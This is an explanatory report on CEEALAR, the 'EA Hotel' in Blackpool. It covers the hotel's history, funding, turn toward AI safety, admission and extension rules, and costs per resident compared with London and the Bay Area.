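# How CEEALAR, the "EA Hotel" in Blackpool, houses independent researchers at low cost

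## What is CEEALAR, and how has it changed since 2018?

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) is a charity in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. It gives people cheap or free rooms and meals in two adjoining former hotels on York Street while they study, do research or start a project. Greg Colbourn opened it in 2018 as the EA Hotel, and many people still call it that. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The hotel at first welcomed people from every branch of the movement, but it now focuses mainly on AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It has nearly closed for lack of money at least twice.

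### Why a hotel, and why Blackpool

Independent researchers study or do research without an employer or university paying for it, so they have to fund their own time. A job takes up most of the week, and grants tend to go to people who already have a track record. London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where effective altruists gather, offer contacts and funders, but the EA Hotel argued in its first fundraising post, in January 2019, that living costs there forced many people into safe, short-term plans. The obvious solution was for a group to move somewhere cheap together, which would let them keep most of their network. People in the movement had discussed this repeatedly before 2018, but the discussions led only to a few group houses, not a cheap hub. Colbourn thought the hard part was getting anyone to move.

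Blackpool was attractive because it had a surplus of hotels. British holidaymakers filled the town until foreign travel became cheap. According to the EA Hotel, the council then tried to preserve tourism as the town's main trade, many hotels never got permission to become housing, and most of those stood vacant. The hotel's organisers described them as some of the cheapest property in the developed world. That was a promotional claim, but Colbourn's price was low. He paid £130,000 from cryptocurrency gains for a 17-bedroom building, or about £7,600 a room. According to CEEALAR, it had traded as the Athena Hotel. The planning rules that kept the price down also required the building to remain, on paper, a hotel open to the public, so Colbourn set the public price high, kept "No Vacancies" signs in the front windows and did not advertise.

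He had also considered South-East Asia, which was as cheap and had better weather, but he had strong ties to Britain and wanted the project within reach. Living in Manchester, about an hour away by car, cost roughly twice as much as living in Blackpool. He and his housemates had moved to Manchester for big-city life but rarely left the house, so he said they might as well have been in Blackpool.

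Colbourn announced the plan on 4 June 2018 and promised to pay for the first year himself. Guests would get a room, vegan meals, cleaning and a small allowance while they worked on whatever they judged most useful. He answered the objection that he could simply give people the money by arguing that it would last as long only if they lived somewhere equally cheap, since the same sum would support a frugal Londoner for about a third of the time. He accepted that, to be consistent, he should also fund people who lived just as cheaply elsewhere.

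A shared house would have cost less, because staff wages made up about a third of the hotel's planned budget. But Colbourn had lived in several shared houses and had never seen housemates organise their shopping and cooking well. He estimated that having hotel staff do the chores would give each guest one or two extra hours a day. The building also had a bar, a dining room and a lounge for group work, as well as private rooms with desks. Rent was such a small part of the budget that a cheaper building, such as a converted warehouse, would have saved little.

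His model was the Chelsea Hotel in New York, where many artists lived without paying rent and some left paintings that later became very valuable. He liked the lack of formal structure, and his guests would only have to pledge to do useful work, without a detailed grant application. He thought he could run things so loosely only because few people would want to live in Blackpool, and he said he would reconsider if demand exceeded the number of rooms. He expected major successes to be rare but argued that one would justify the whole project, while failure would cost about £50,000, from reselling the building at a loss and half a year of running costs.

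### From hotel to charity, 2018 to 2020

Demand was higher than he had expected. The widely read blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the project in August 2018, and *The Economist* covered it in September, according to *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. By January 2019 the hotel had around 20 residents and could offer newcomers only dormitory beds until the end of March.

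Money was the harder problem. Colbourn had expected to cover several years of costs if the cryptocurrency market kept at least a third of its value. Prices then fell steeply, and in January 2019 the EA Hotel, which had enough money to last until May, asked the public for £130,000 to extend its runway (the time it could keep operating on the money it had) to 18 months. A stretch target of £300,000 would also pay for the derelict hotel next door, which was on sale for £50,000 to £55,000, needed about £20,000 of initial repairs and would house another 15 people. In the longer term, the organisers saw room for more than 300 people in the street's vacant and half-empty hotels, which they thought would put Blackpool on a par with London and the Bay Area.

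One reader asked whether it would be better to do a careful cost-benefit analysis first, or to copy the model in the United States or mainland Europe, before enlarging the original. Colbourn's side replied that a door through the party wall would create one big building with a single kitchen, laundry and staff, and that adding beds was better than becoming more selective. Colbourn later bought the building next door himself, but it wasn't ready for use for several more years.

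The public gave less than the hotel had hoped. In October 2019, when running costs were about £5,700 a month, the hotel published its fifth appeal, headed "Out of runway!" (EA Hotel, 2019). By then, just over 50 people other than Colbourn had given around £36,000 in total. A commenter who appears to be Colbourn replied to the appeal that any further support from him would start to threaten his financial independence. Within about two weeks, £9,500 in new donations and about £4,000 in late payments from residents had pushed the closing date back to the beginning of February 2020. The hotel appealed again in January and November 2020.

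In between, the hotel changed its name and legal form. On 3 June 2020 it registered as a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of English charity that can own property and employ people in its own name. Colbourn had planned this from the start. He wanted several donors to have a stake in the place, and he intended to give the charity the building, which its accounts now list at £135,000. Registration narrowed the scheme slightly. CEEALAR's *The EA Hotel is now the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research* explained that the hotel would no longer subsidise people who were "earning to give", or doing well-paid work in order to donate the proceeds.

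The pandemic began in the same months, and there is little record of how the hotel got through it. In 2023, an operations manager wrote on the crowdfunding page that later became Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (2025) that the charity had lost contact with former guests because of Covid and the resulting staff turnover, and that its records still had large gaps.

### Grants, refusals and a second building

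As a charity, CEEALAR came to depend on a few large grants. The first big funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term future, which had given over $80,000 by June 2022. Another was the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Grants made up almost two thirds of CEEALAR's income in the year to October 2022. FTX collapsed the following month. Colbourn and his fellow trustees wrote in their annual reports, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, that they had reported the matter to the Charity Commission, the regulator, as a serious incident. They planned to watch developments for six years before treating the grant as safe, presumably in case someone tried to claw it back.

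The charity also spent much of 2022 and 2023 on its buildings. It took no new grantees (residents whose stay it pays for in whole or part) from mid-May to the end of July 2022 while it carried out maintenance. Colbourn oversaw a renovation next door, at 34 York Street, meant to raise capacity from 14–18 grantees to around 30. In August 2023 the trustees expected the work to finish by October, but a year later they wrote that it had ended in spring 2023. Colbourn had donated the building to CEEALAR by August 2024.

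The larger hotel soon ran short of money. In November 2023 CEEALAR (2023) announced that SFF, its largest single donor, had rejected its application in the latest round, leaving it with less than four months of runway. Colbourn offered to match donations up to £25,000, partly to see whether others also thought the hotel worth funding. If others gave the full amount, the resulting £50,000 would keep the hotel open until the end of May and give it time to apply to SFF again. When asked about a possible shortfall, he put the chance that he would pay for those months anyway at 90%, dropping to 65% if too few other people gave significant sums. CEEALAR's applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that serve the movement itself, had also failed so far, and it openly asked the fund's managers whether they saw a role for this kind of infrastructure.

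Gifts from former residents and supporters extended CEEALAR's runway by several months. When little more than a month was left, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant that covered the rest of 2024. CEEALAR (2024) announced this grant along with another full year of funding from EAIF, and told applicants that its funding was secure through 2025. It did not give the size of either grant. The trustees also list SFF among the funders for the year to October 2024. EAIF and SFF had both refused to fund the hotel by the end of 2023, but were funding it again within a year.

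The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page for CEEALAR shows how uneven this income was.

| Financial period ending 31 October | Income | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 | +£2,592 |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 | +£21,883 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 | −£11,655 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | +£118,921 |

The 2021 figures may cover more than twelve months, since the charity registered in June 2020 and no earlier accounts appear. The 2024 surplus raised reserves from four months of operating costs to twelve. The balance sheets for October 2022 and October 2023 both list £89,649 owed on a "Directors' Loan Account", but the reports published with them state that the charity has no debts. The lender was most likely Colbourn, who was executive director at the time, but the trustees do not explain the entry.

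The rooms did not fill as soon as the money arrived. Grantees occupied 56% of capacity in the year to October 2024, against a target of 80%, and the trustees attributed part of the shortfall to the months when funds were low. Grantee numbers also seem to have dropped in 2024. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* counted 60 grantees for that year. The charity later reported 66 for 2025, up 36% on the year before, which implies about 49 in 2024.

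### The turn towards AI safety

AI safety researchers stayed at the hotel from the beginning, alongside people founding charities or organising events for the movement. In 2023 the operations manager estimated that between a third and a half of guests at any one time worked on AI safety. During the funding crisis in late 2023, CEEALAR redefined its stated goal as getting more and better people to work on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do severe harm across the world. It gave advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as examples. CEEALAR's early 2024 call for residents, *Applications open*, began with the same aim. Its sample grantees included a machine learning engineer retraining for safety research and a mathematics graduate working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

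From September 2024, CEEALAR focused its outreach and events on AI safety, while still considering applicants from other fields. It called this period the "AI Winter Season", after the term for a time when funding for AI research and interest in it decline. CEEALAR's *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel* gave the end of January 2025 as the season's closing date and invited people from technical research, conceptual research, policy, and outreach and field building to live together. CEEALAR hoped that workshops, hackathons and chance meetings would be productive. It had room for up to 30 people. It was run by two staff members and some volunteers, and said it could use some help.

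Conviction and funding both pushed CEEALAR toward AI, and their effects are hard to separate. Colbourn had come to see AI as the most urgent cause. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he announced that after nearly seven years he would step down as executive director to campaign for slowing or pausing the development of the most powerful AI. The grant that saved the hotel in 2024 came from an AI safety fund, and CEEALAR announced its AI season in the same post as that grant. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, warned in late 2025 against committing too heavily to the belief that AI will bring disaster within a few years, though he accepted that the charity might have to go where the funding was. CEEALAR (2025) replied that it remained "roughly cause-neutral" and was going where talent and opportunities were concentrated, but agreed that it had to fit "funding realities" to keep operating.

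The hotel has also become a venue for events. Colbourn's original plan had included workshops and retreats. After Wytham Abbey, an effective altruism conference venue near Oxford, closed in 2024, CEEALAR promoted itself as the alternative, offering catered events for up to 20 people on a pay-what-you-can basis. Its guests have included ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps; the campaign group PauseAI; Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons; and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

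### New management and the position in late 2026

Attila Ujvari took over as executive director in the summer of 2025. He had led healthcare and personnel teams for the US Army and later worked in product management and start-up mentoring. Colbourn, who had done the job unpaid and mostly part-time, remained chair of trustees. CEEALAR made the job a full-time, salaried post and set out to turn the residency into an "incubator" for research and new organisations. Its plans for 2026 included a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people and two long hackathons.

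The finances were again precarious. In August 2025 the trustees wrote that a significant grant, from a funder they did not name, had covered operating costs to the middle of 2026. But a few months later CEEALAR had only about four months of money left, enough to last until spring. It appealed for £30,000 to repair a nineteenth-century roof at risk of collapse, and for a 2026 budget of £270,000, about 63% more than it had spent in the year to October 2024. CEEALAR gave its funding gap as £330,000, or about 90% of the budget, but 90% of £270,000 is £243,000. The appeal's crowdfunding page showed $3,226 raised towards a $150,000 target, and much of the money raised came from earlier campaigns on the same page.

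CEEALAR nonetheless outlasted the four months. In April 2026 it was accepting applications for a community of 15 to 20 residents, with places for grantees working on existential risk and for patrons, who pay the market rate. AISafety.com, which collects resources for people entering AI safety, advertised a hackathon there for 17 to 20 September 2026, with free rooms and meals. The site told applicants that the other residents worked mostly on AI safety.

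The latest available accounts end in October 2024, and no funder, staff count or occupancy rate for 2026 was found. There is also no public information on whether CEEALAR raised the money for the roof or started the fellowship.

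## Who gets in, what do they receive, and how long can they stay?

CEEALAR takes two kinds of resident: grantees, whose work it has judged worth supporting, and patrons, who pay the market rate. Its latest published terms, on its application page in April 2026, allow both groups a first stay of up to six weeks, down from the 90 days it offered in November 2025. Grantees can then extend by up to three months at a time, to a total of twelve months. *Grantee Residency*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's main website, repeated the six-week terms in May 2026.

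### Applying

Applicants spend 30 to 60 minutes on a form, describing their project, its timeline and why living at the hotel matters to it. Staff usually answer within two weeks, but they may delay a decision until eight weeks before the arrival date because CEEALAR wants to form groups that arrive at the same time and can collaborate. Someone applying in January to come in September might hear nothing until July, unless they ask for an earlier answer.

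Grantees must be working on AI safety, other global catastrophic risks or longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-run future. The charity's legal purposes are much wider. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) lists support for learning and research "in all fields of academic study". A reader who worked in global health and had recently enjoyed a stay was disappointed when CEEALAR narrowed its focus to catastrophic risks. Under the 2026 terms, that reader could return only as a patron.

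CEEALAR doesn't ask for credentials, and in 2024 it told people who worried about their lack of experience that they might be ideal grantees. It does ask what applicants would gain from the hotel that they couldn't get elsewhere. In December 2022 it had explained that it would probably make less difference if it hosted only people who could already find professional work in the movement. An applicant with several other offers therefore has a weaker case on this point than one with none, which is partly why critics fear that the hotel attracts people whom other funders reject.

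Patrons pay at least £30 a night. When CEEALAR made this route more visible in 2024, it told patrons that it would not assess their stay as a grant or require them to work on particular causes, and that they could skip its impact measurement. It still vets them to protect the community. In February 2025 CEEALAR had the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism vet every applicant, but by November it no longer mentioned that team. By April 2026 every guest had to complete a survey on leaving, with different versions for patrons and grantees.

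A grantee at the top of the scale pays £900 a month, the same as a patron pays for thirty nights at the minimum rate. The grantee also has to pass an assessment.

### The vote and the GiveDirectly bar

Under the most recent procedure CEEALAR has described, which was online in September 2025, the community manager or any one trustee can decide alone on stays of 30 days or less. For longer stays, one of them interviews promising applicants by video. A report then goes to a committee of trustees, advisers and the community manager, who score the application. A majority of the trustees and advisers assessing it decides, but any trustee can veto the application. If a trustee or adviser contests an application, the group discusses it further and the trustees decide. If the 30-day limit still applies, anyone who wants the full six-week first stay has to go through the longer procedure.

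The score compares the proposed work with a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. When there are rooms to spare, the work's expected value (the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) must at least equal that of giving GiveDirectly the cost of the stay. CEEALAR put the cost of hosting someone at under £1,100 a month. At that price, a 90-day stay has to look at least as good as a £3,300 donation, and a six-week stay as good as one of about £1,500.

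A project can pass even if it will probably fail. Suppose it has a 1% chance of doing as much good as a £330,000 donation and will otherwise achieve nothing. Its expected value is £3,300, which is enough for the 90 days.

The committee raises the bar as rooms fill. If it doubled the bar, the same stay would have to match a £6,600 donation. The EA Hotel was already varying its minimum standard this way in January 2019. The trustees' target of 80% occupancy leaves them a room to offer a promising applicant. Grantee numbers fell well short of that target in the year to October 2024, so the bar was probably close to its lowest for much of that year, unless the shortage of money pushed it up.

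With a common scale, the committee can rank a philosopher against a programmer, and it has to expect more from a long stay than from a short one. But the score is a forecast by a handful of people, and for AI safety work it depends mostly on assumptions that nobody can check at the time. Researchers can't measure in advance how three months of private study will affect the risk from AI, whereas they can measure what cash does for poor households. An assessor who thinks the risk from AI is large and reducible could score a mediocre project at many times the threshold, while a sceptic could score a good one near zero. This weakly suggests that the threshold probably excludes few AI safety applicants whom the committee already considers competent.

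Passing the bar also shows only that the work looks better than cash transfers. The £3,300 might still do more for AI safety elsewhere. Colbourn's 2018 test was stricter, at least in theory. He compared the good done by a year at the hotel with the good from donating its cost to the most effective charity, plus whatever good the guest would have done otherwise.

Nobody holds grantees to the forecast afterwards. CEEALAR required them to pledge to "work towards doing the most good that I can", but not to prove that their stay had produced more than it cost. It relied on Colbourn's argument that one major success could justify the whole project.

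CEEALAR does not appear to have published its scores or an acceptance rate. In 2024 it set a target of 5 to 12 good applications a month, or 60 to 144 a year, and in 2025 it hosted 66 grantees. If applications stayed within that range, it probably accepted nearly half of them or more, though some of the 66 may have arrived in 2024.

### Getting an extension

Extending a stay has become harder. Under CEEALAR's *Extension policy*, which was still online in November 2025, a grantee could get a first extension mainly by fitting in and not being disruptive. A second extension depended on productive work, and a third on plans for after the stay, such as applying for jobs or grants.

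By January 2026 the charity wanted evidence of productive work before granting even the first extension. According to CEEALAR's *Extend your stay*, a grantee must also show that the work wouldn't be done as productively elsewhere and present a plan with measurable milestones. For the next extension, output has to be substantially better than it would have been without the hotel. After that, CEEALAR looks for outside interest, such as job interviews, collaborations or encouragement from funders.

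Grantees must support every claim with links, figures and specific examples, and CEEALAR prefers three to five well-documented achievements to a long list. The figures can include page views, users or karma (a post's score from readers' votes on the EA Forum), although CEEALAR tells newcomers on its application page that it cares about their impact, "not your EA Forum karma". Grantees whose work is private can offer a mentor's testimonial or a demonstration instead. Those who fell short of their plans must explain what happened and what they learned. Staff and advisers also consider whether someone else could do more good with the room, so a grantee who has done well can still lose it to a stronger applicant.

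These rules suit people who publish posts or build software better than people working through a textbook. CEEALAR acknowledged in 2022 that the results of self-study are hard to quantify. A grantee on a six-week stay also has only about a month of work to show when asking to stay longer.

Under the old terms, a 90-day first stay and three 90-day extensions came to 360 days. The first stay is now six weeks, and three three-month extensions bring the total to about ten and a half months, so staying a full year takes a fourth extension. People can normally stay as grantees for no more than one year in any two, although managers and trustees can make exceptions.

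### Room, food, money and visas

Residents get a private bedroom or share with one other person. They also get workspaces, fast internet and vegan food, but bring their own computers. Breakfast and lunch are self-service, and residents take turns cooking a communal dinner. Grantees contribute between nothing and £900 a month on a sliding scale.

Some grantees also receive a stipend, a small cash allowance for other living costs. CEEALAR decides who gets one based on the applicant's finances and the project's strategic importance, and it doesn't publish the amount. In August 2025 the trustees still described a "moderate stipend" as part of the offer. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) records £2,993.60 spent on stipends in the year to October 2023, so few people can have received much in that period. The hotel hosted 60 grantees in calendar year 2023, which makes the average roughly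 £50 each. At the £30 a week that Colbourn promised in 2018, the total would have covered stipends for fewer than two people for a year.

Most grantees from abroad come without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, and CEEALAR will write a supporting letter. In 2022, CEEALAR noted that the standard visa allowed six months. For many foreign residents, immigration rules probably allow a shorter single stay than the hotel does.

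### What has changed since 2018

| | Colbourn's plan, June 2018 | Latest published terms, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest stay as a grantee | Two years | One year in any two |
| First stay | No fixed length; perhaps a three-month probation | Up to six weeks |
| Charge to grantees | None | £0–900 a month |
| Cash allowance | £30 a week | According to need; amount unpublished |
| Cooking | Staff | Residents take turns at dinner |
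| Application | Residency form or video call, and a pledge; no detailed grant application | Project form; video interview for stays over 30 days |
| Decision on stays over a month | Four of five trustees | Majority of trustees and advisers; any trustee can veto |
| Progress checks | Perhaps a one-page report every three months | Evidence for each extension; survey on leaving |

In December 2022, CEEALAR still let anyone who remained reasonably productive stay for up to two years. By February 2024, its stated maximum was one year. CEEALAR now tells grantees to treat the hotel as a stepping stone, which is a reason to limit stays but doesn't explain why the limit halved. The funding crisis of late 2023 may have contributed to the change. The shorter limit probably affected few people, since most stayed only a few months.

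CEEALAR explained the shorter first stay in November 2025, writing that staff who live and work alongside residents can see how they think, collaborate and respond to setbacks, so a short trial followed by a demand for evidence is a cheap way to take risks on unproven people. Sasha Cooper, the former trustee, had argued similarly on CEEALAR's crowdfunding page that a funder who pays a lump sum has to choose carefully at the start, whereas the hotel can watch the work, help when it goes badly and therefore admit a wider range of people.

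In 2018, by contrast, Colbourn suspected that stays of one to two years would do the most good, because people who came for a month or two could more easily have done the same work elsewhere. The hotel can reconcile the two views by using the first six weeks to find people worth keeping for a year, as long as the trial doesn't discourage slow projects.

One commenter on CEEALAR's 2025 appeal objected to its plan to add structured fellowships. The commenter thought the movement lacked a place to work "without constantly performing for funders", and gave the example of a researcher whose idea would show results only after months. The commenter also thought the hotel's process for evaluating residents was "already pretty good" at dealing with people who slack off.

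CEEALAR defended its planned fellowships to another reader by saying that some residents drift when they have too little structure, and that funders find subsidised housing for self-directed people vague and hard to evaluate. Pressure from funders probably influenced both the fellowships and the extension rules.

Colbourn had warned that he would reconsider relying on a simple pledge if demand was high, and the hotel filled within months. His voting rule was designed for a board of five, including the hotel manager and a guest representative, but the charity has had three trustees since it registered, so the rule never became workable.

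Paid staff still cooked the nightly meal in December 2022, but by February 2025 residents were taking turns. CEEALAR has published no reason for the change, though it probably wanted to save on wages. With 15 to 20 residents and one cook a night, each person cooks once every two or three weeks, so the rota takes up little of the time that Colbourn wanted to save them.

Supervision was closer in the early years than he had planned. By January 2019, the EA Hotel was asking residents to meet one-to-one with management every week, to help them stay accountable. In 2022, CEEALAR again described weekly one-to-ones, along with group meetings about goals. It asked people to report even when they had done very little, so that staff could work out how to help. In November 2025, CEEALAR listed regular check-ins with staff among the improvements it planned for 2026, so the earlier meetings may have lapsed.

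## What does a resident-year cost, and how does that compare with London or the Bay Area?

Housing and feeding one grantee for twelve months probably cost CEEALAR between £9,900 and £11,000 in the year to October 2024, the most recent year with filed accounts. Colbourn's 2018 estimate was £5,700, or about £7,300 in 2024 prices. The hotel is still much cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area, but London now costs only about one and a half times as much as the hotel, down from 2.6 times on Colbourn's figures.

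### The 2018 estimate

Colbourn's budget assumed 16 guests with a room each, plus a live-in manager on £20,000 a year. He allowed £2.75 per person per day for food and gave each guest a stipend of £30 a week for everything the hotel didn't provide. The annual budget was £87,000, including about £30,000 for staff. Per guest, that is roughly £1,880 for staff, £1,560 for the stipend, £1,070 for food (including the manager's) and £930 for bills, laundry and everything else.

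Those items add up to about £5,440, not £5,700. Colbourn's announcement contained both totals and also gave two monthly prices, £780 and £825, for a paying guest who would cover a free guest's costs as well as their own. The lower price implies a cost of about £5,460 a year and the higher one about £5,730. He probably revised the budget and updated only some of the numbers.

He left out the cost of the building because he expected it to hold its value. At the 7% rental yield he mentioned, a £130,000 building would rent for £9,100 a year, which would have added about £570 per guest.

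The cost per person depended heavily on how many people came. If guests shared rooms, the hotel could hold 35 people, and Colbourn put the cost at about £4,000 each. The total would rise from about £91,000 to £140,000, so each of the 19 extra people would add around £2,570, almost exactly the cost of one person's food and stipend. The other £50,000 or so of the total was fixed.

The average cost per resident was therefore more than twice the marginal cost of adding one more. With eight guests, the average would have been about £8,800. The £4,000 figure looks optimistic because it seems to be based on staff hired for 16 guests looking after twice as many.

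### What the hotel has spent since

The hotel has published several cost figures, calculated in different ways. The table converts them to costs per resident-year, using approximate exchange rates from the time for the dollar amounts.

| Source and date | Figure given | Cost of a resident-year | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbourn, June 2018 | £5,700 a year | £5,700 | 16 |
| EA Hotel, January 2019 | £6,000 a year | £6,000 | About 20 |
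| EA Hotel, November 2019 | £110,400 for 7,600 person-days | £5,300 | About 14 on average |
| Donors' comments to CEEALAR, 2023 | $1,400 a month | About £13,400 | Not given |
| CEEALAR, late 2023 | £625 a month | £7,500 | 20 |
| CEEALAR, 2024 | Just under $1,000 a month | About £9,400 | Target of 20 |
| CEEALAR, 2025 | Under £1,100 a month | Under £13,200 | 15–20 |

The November 2019 figure is the best early evidence because it comes from money already spent. The total can't include the building, which cost more than that. Residents had contributed £17,900 of the total, so the cost to donors and Colbourn was closer to £4,400 a resident-year. If the person-days include live-in staff, the cost per resident was somewhat higher. Still, Colbourn's forecast was about right for the first eighteen months.

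The 2023 figures are harder to reconcile. Potential donors on CEEALAR's crowdfunding page discussed a cost of $1,400 a month, or around £1,100, and the operations manager did not dispute it when replying. Late that year, CEEALAR told donors that hosting an average of 20 grantees cost £12,500 a month, or £625 each. But its accounts show spending of £196,162 in the year to October 2023, which is about £16,300 a month, or £14,500 even without repairs.

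The number of residents that year is also uncertain. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2021/22* (2022) gave the original building's capacity as 14 to 18 grantees and its occupancy as about 80% since March 2023. The accounts imply a monthly cost of £1,090 per resident with 15 residents, very close to the donors' figure, and £820 with 20, so the £625 figure was too low in either case.

The following year, CEEALAR spent £165,577, and its trustees said grantees filled 56% of capacity. CEEALAR advertised room for up to 27 people on one page in 2024 and up to 30 on another, which suggests an average of 15 to 17 grantees. That works out to £9,900 to £11,000 per grantee a year, or £820 to £910 a month. This is probably a little too high, since the spending also paid for hosting patrons and events.

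UK consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between June 2018 and October 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics. The £5,300 recorded in 2019 would be about £6,700 in 2024 prices, so the real cost per resident has risen by roughly half to two thirds. The increase is larger without stipends. The £5,700 in Colbourn's original plan included £1,560 in cash for each guest, whereas CEEALAR paid about £3,000 in stipends to all its grantees combined in the year to October 2023. If stipends stayed that low in 2024, the real cost of room, board and staff had nearly doubled since the plan.

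Wages account for much of the increase. CEEALAR spent £83,000 on them in the year to October 2023, compared with the £30,000 Colbourn had planned for a single building. Its energy bill rose from £14,100 to £21,800 in a year. At the time, it also had a second building to run, with too few grantees to fill it.

In 2025 CEEALAR was still telling donors on its GoFundMe page that a resident cost about £6,000 a year, less than half the maximum given on its website. Costs may have risen since. If CEEALAR raised and spent the £270,000 it budgeted for 2026, it would spend £13,500 to £18,000 per person on a community of 15 to 20, although that budget also covers fellowships and other programmes.

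### What the figures leave out

The early figures depended on a lot of unpaid work, including Colbourn's. When CEEALAR replaced him, it acknowledged that he had worked close to full time for the first year or so. At 2024 occupancy, every £10,000 of his successor's salary adds about £600 to the cost of a resident-year.

The hotel relied more on volunteers in early 2019, which was one reason its costs fell. CEEALAR later recounted that during the funding crisis of 2023–24, guests took over day-to-day tasks so that staff could look for money, and Wytham Abbey gave it equipment. The charity's register entry, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, lists only one volunteer for that year, so it presumably excludes the guests. The residents' dinner rota is also unpaid work, at around 40 hours a year each if a meal takes two hours.

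Low spending may also have worn out the staff. The operations manager wrote in 2023 that staff burnout had been a recurring problem, and that most of CEEALAR's serious failures had affected staff rather than guests.

The accounts for 2022 and 2023 include no charge for rent or depreciation. The two buildings and the initial repairs to the second cost about £205,000 at 2018–19 prices. A 7% return on that total would add about £900 to the cost of a resident-year, or more if the renovation went over the estimate. The roof is prominent in CEEALAR's appeals, but a £30,000 repair that lasts twenty years adds less than £100 to the cost of each resident-year. CEEALAR does, however, have to find the cash all at once.

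Residents seem to pay for most of their own travel, since CEEALAR spent less than £2,700 on travel in the year to October 2023. A £300 return journey adds £300 to the cost of a resident-year if one person stays the whole year, but £2,600 if different people each stay for six weeks. Some short-term residents will also be paying rent on a home elsewhere. The shorter first stay therefore makes each month of work more expensive, though it may be a good way to test people.

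### London

Colbourn thought that a frugal person could live in London on £15,000 a year, 2.6 times the hotel's £5,700. He concluded that a Londoner would have to be about four times as productive as the average hotel guest to be worth funding instead. The second ratio is higher because he allowed for the cooking, cleaning and laundry that the hotel did for its guests.

The ratio would reach four only if those services raised a guest's output by about 52%. Colbourn estimated that they saved one to two hours a day. Adding two hours to an eight-hour working day is a gain of 25%, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Adding one hour gives about three, so a factor of three is a fairer reading of his numbers. A ratio of four would require guests to have worked less than four hours a day before they moved in, and then to spend all the time they saved on work.

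The gap is smaller now. For most of 2025, the Home Office required foreign students to show they had £1,483 a month to live on in London, or about £17,800 a year. A fair comparison has to include spending money for the hotel resident, since few grantees now seem to get a stipend. Adding Colbourn's £30 a week, or about £2,000 a year in 2024 prices, brings the hotel's cost to between £11,900 and £13,000. London therefore costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much.

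The Home Office's figure for the rest of the UK was £1,136 a month, or about £13,600 a year, barely more than the hotel's cost. These figures are minimums for a visa, and many people would struggle to live on them. They also don't cover a workspace, staff or housemates doing similar work. Still, most of the saving now seems to come from leaving London, and a researcher who rented a cheap room in another northern town could probably live on about the same money.

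### The Bay Area

One early donor gave £3,200 in March 2019, partly because the hotel compared well with the Bay Area. The donor converted £5,700 to about $7,500 and thought it would be very hard to rent a room in the Bay Area for that much a year, even before buying food. This was only an impression, but it still holds at the hotel's higher 2024 cost, which converts to $13,000 or $14,000 a year with meals included. The US housing department's benchmark rent for a modest studio in San Francisco, including basic utilities, has been above $2,000 a month in recent years, or more than $24,000 a year. Sharing a house would narrow the gap.

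The donor also named two options that could be cheaper than Blackpool. Someone living with parents or a partner might add only $200 to $400 a month to the household's food and utility bills, and rents are lower in much of Asia and Eastern Europe. Not everyone can live with family or wants to adjust to a new country, and neither option puts a researcher among colleagues. But the hotel saves no money for people who can use these options, so its community has to justify the cost.

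A commenter on Colbourn's 2018 announcement made the much bolder claim that, by the commenter's reckoning, a funder's money would go 36 times as far in Blackpool as in the Bay Area. Instead of giving a project $150,000 to support three people in the Bay Area for six months, a funder could give it $50,000 to support six people in Blackpool for three years, which is twice the people for six times as long at a third of the cost.

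The multiplication is right, but the Blackpool grant is much too small to fund 18 resident-years. It would cover less than $2,800 for each, when Colbourn's own estimate was about $7,600 at the exchange rate of the time. Using his estimate cuts Blackpool's advantage to a factor of 13. Even that overstates the advantage, because the Bay Area project was getting $100,000 per person per year, which is a professional's salary and expenses rather than the cost of living there.

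### Research grants

CEEALAR made a similar comparison when it sought donations in 2024. It said it cost just under $1,000 a month, while supporting an independent researcher cost $5,500 on average, a figure it calculated from grants made by effective altruism funds. That is a ratio of about five and a half. A year earlier, its operations manager had put the ratio at about three.

A grant of $5,500 a month may have to cover tax, equipment, travel, health insurance and savings, and sometimes a family. A hotel resident has to pay for these some other way or go without. A funder can support more people through the hotel, but those people get much less, and some good researchers couldn't accept the terms.

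A funder could also combine the two by paying for a researcher to stay as a patron. This would cost £900 a month plus about £170 in spending money, or around $1,400 in total. That is a quarter of the average grant, though it still provides no salary. Unlike CEEALAR's figure, this price doesn't depend on the hotel reaching its target of 20 residents.

### Patrons and the cost of one more resident

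The minimum patron rate of £30 a night comes to £10,950 a year, at the top of the range for the hotel's average cost in 2024, so a patron paying that rate barely covers their own costs. But CEEALAR told applicants in November 2025 that all the proceeds from patrons' stays support grantees. That can be true when the rooms would otherwise be empty, because the hotel has to pay its staff and heat the building anyway.

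One more resident probably costs CEEALAR about £10 a day. It charged that much in November 2025 for a visitor sharing a resident's room, and in 2018 Colbourn had planned to charge £10 to £15 for the same thing. The accounts give a similar estimate. In the year to October 2023, CEEALAR recorded £39,900 of "direct expenses", probably mostly food and household supplies. With 15 to 20 residents, that is £5.50 to £7.30 per resident per day, before any extra heating or laundry.

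A patron in a room that would otherwise be empty therefore contributes about £20 a night, or £600 a month, towards everyone else's costs. If the hotel is full, the patron takes a place that a grantee could have had, and the payment covers little more than an average share of the bills.

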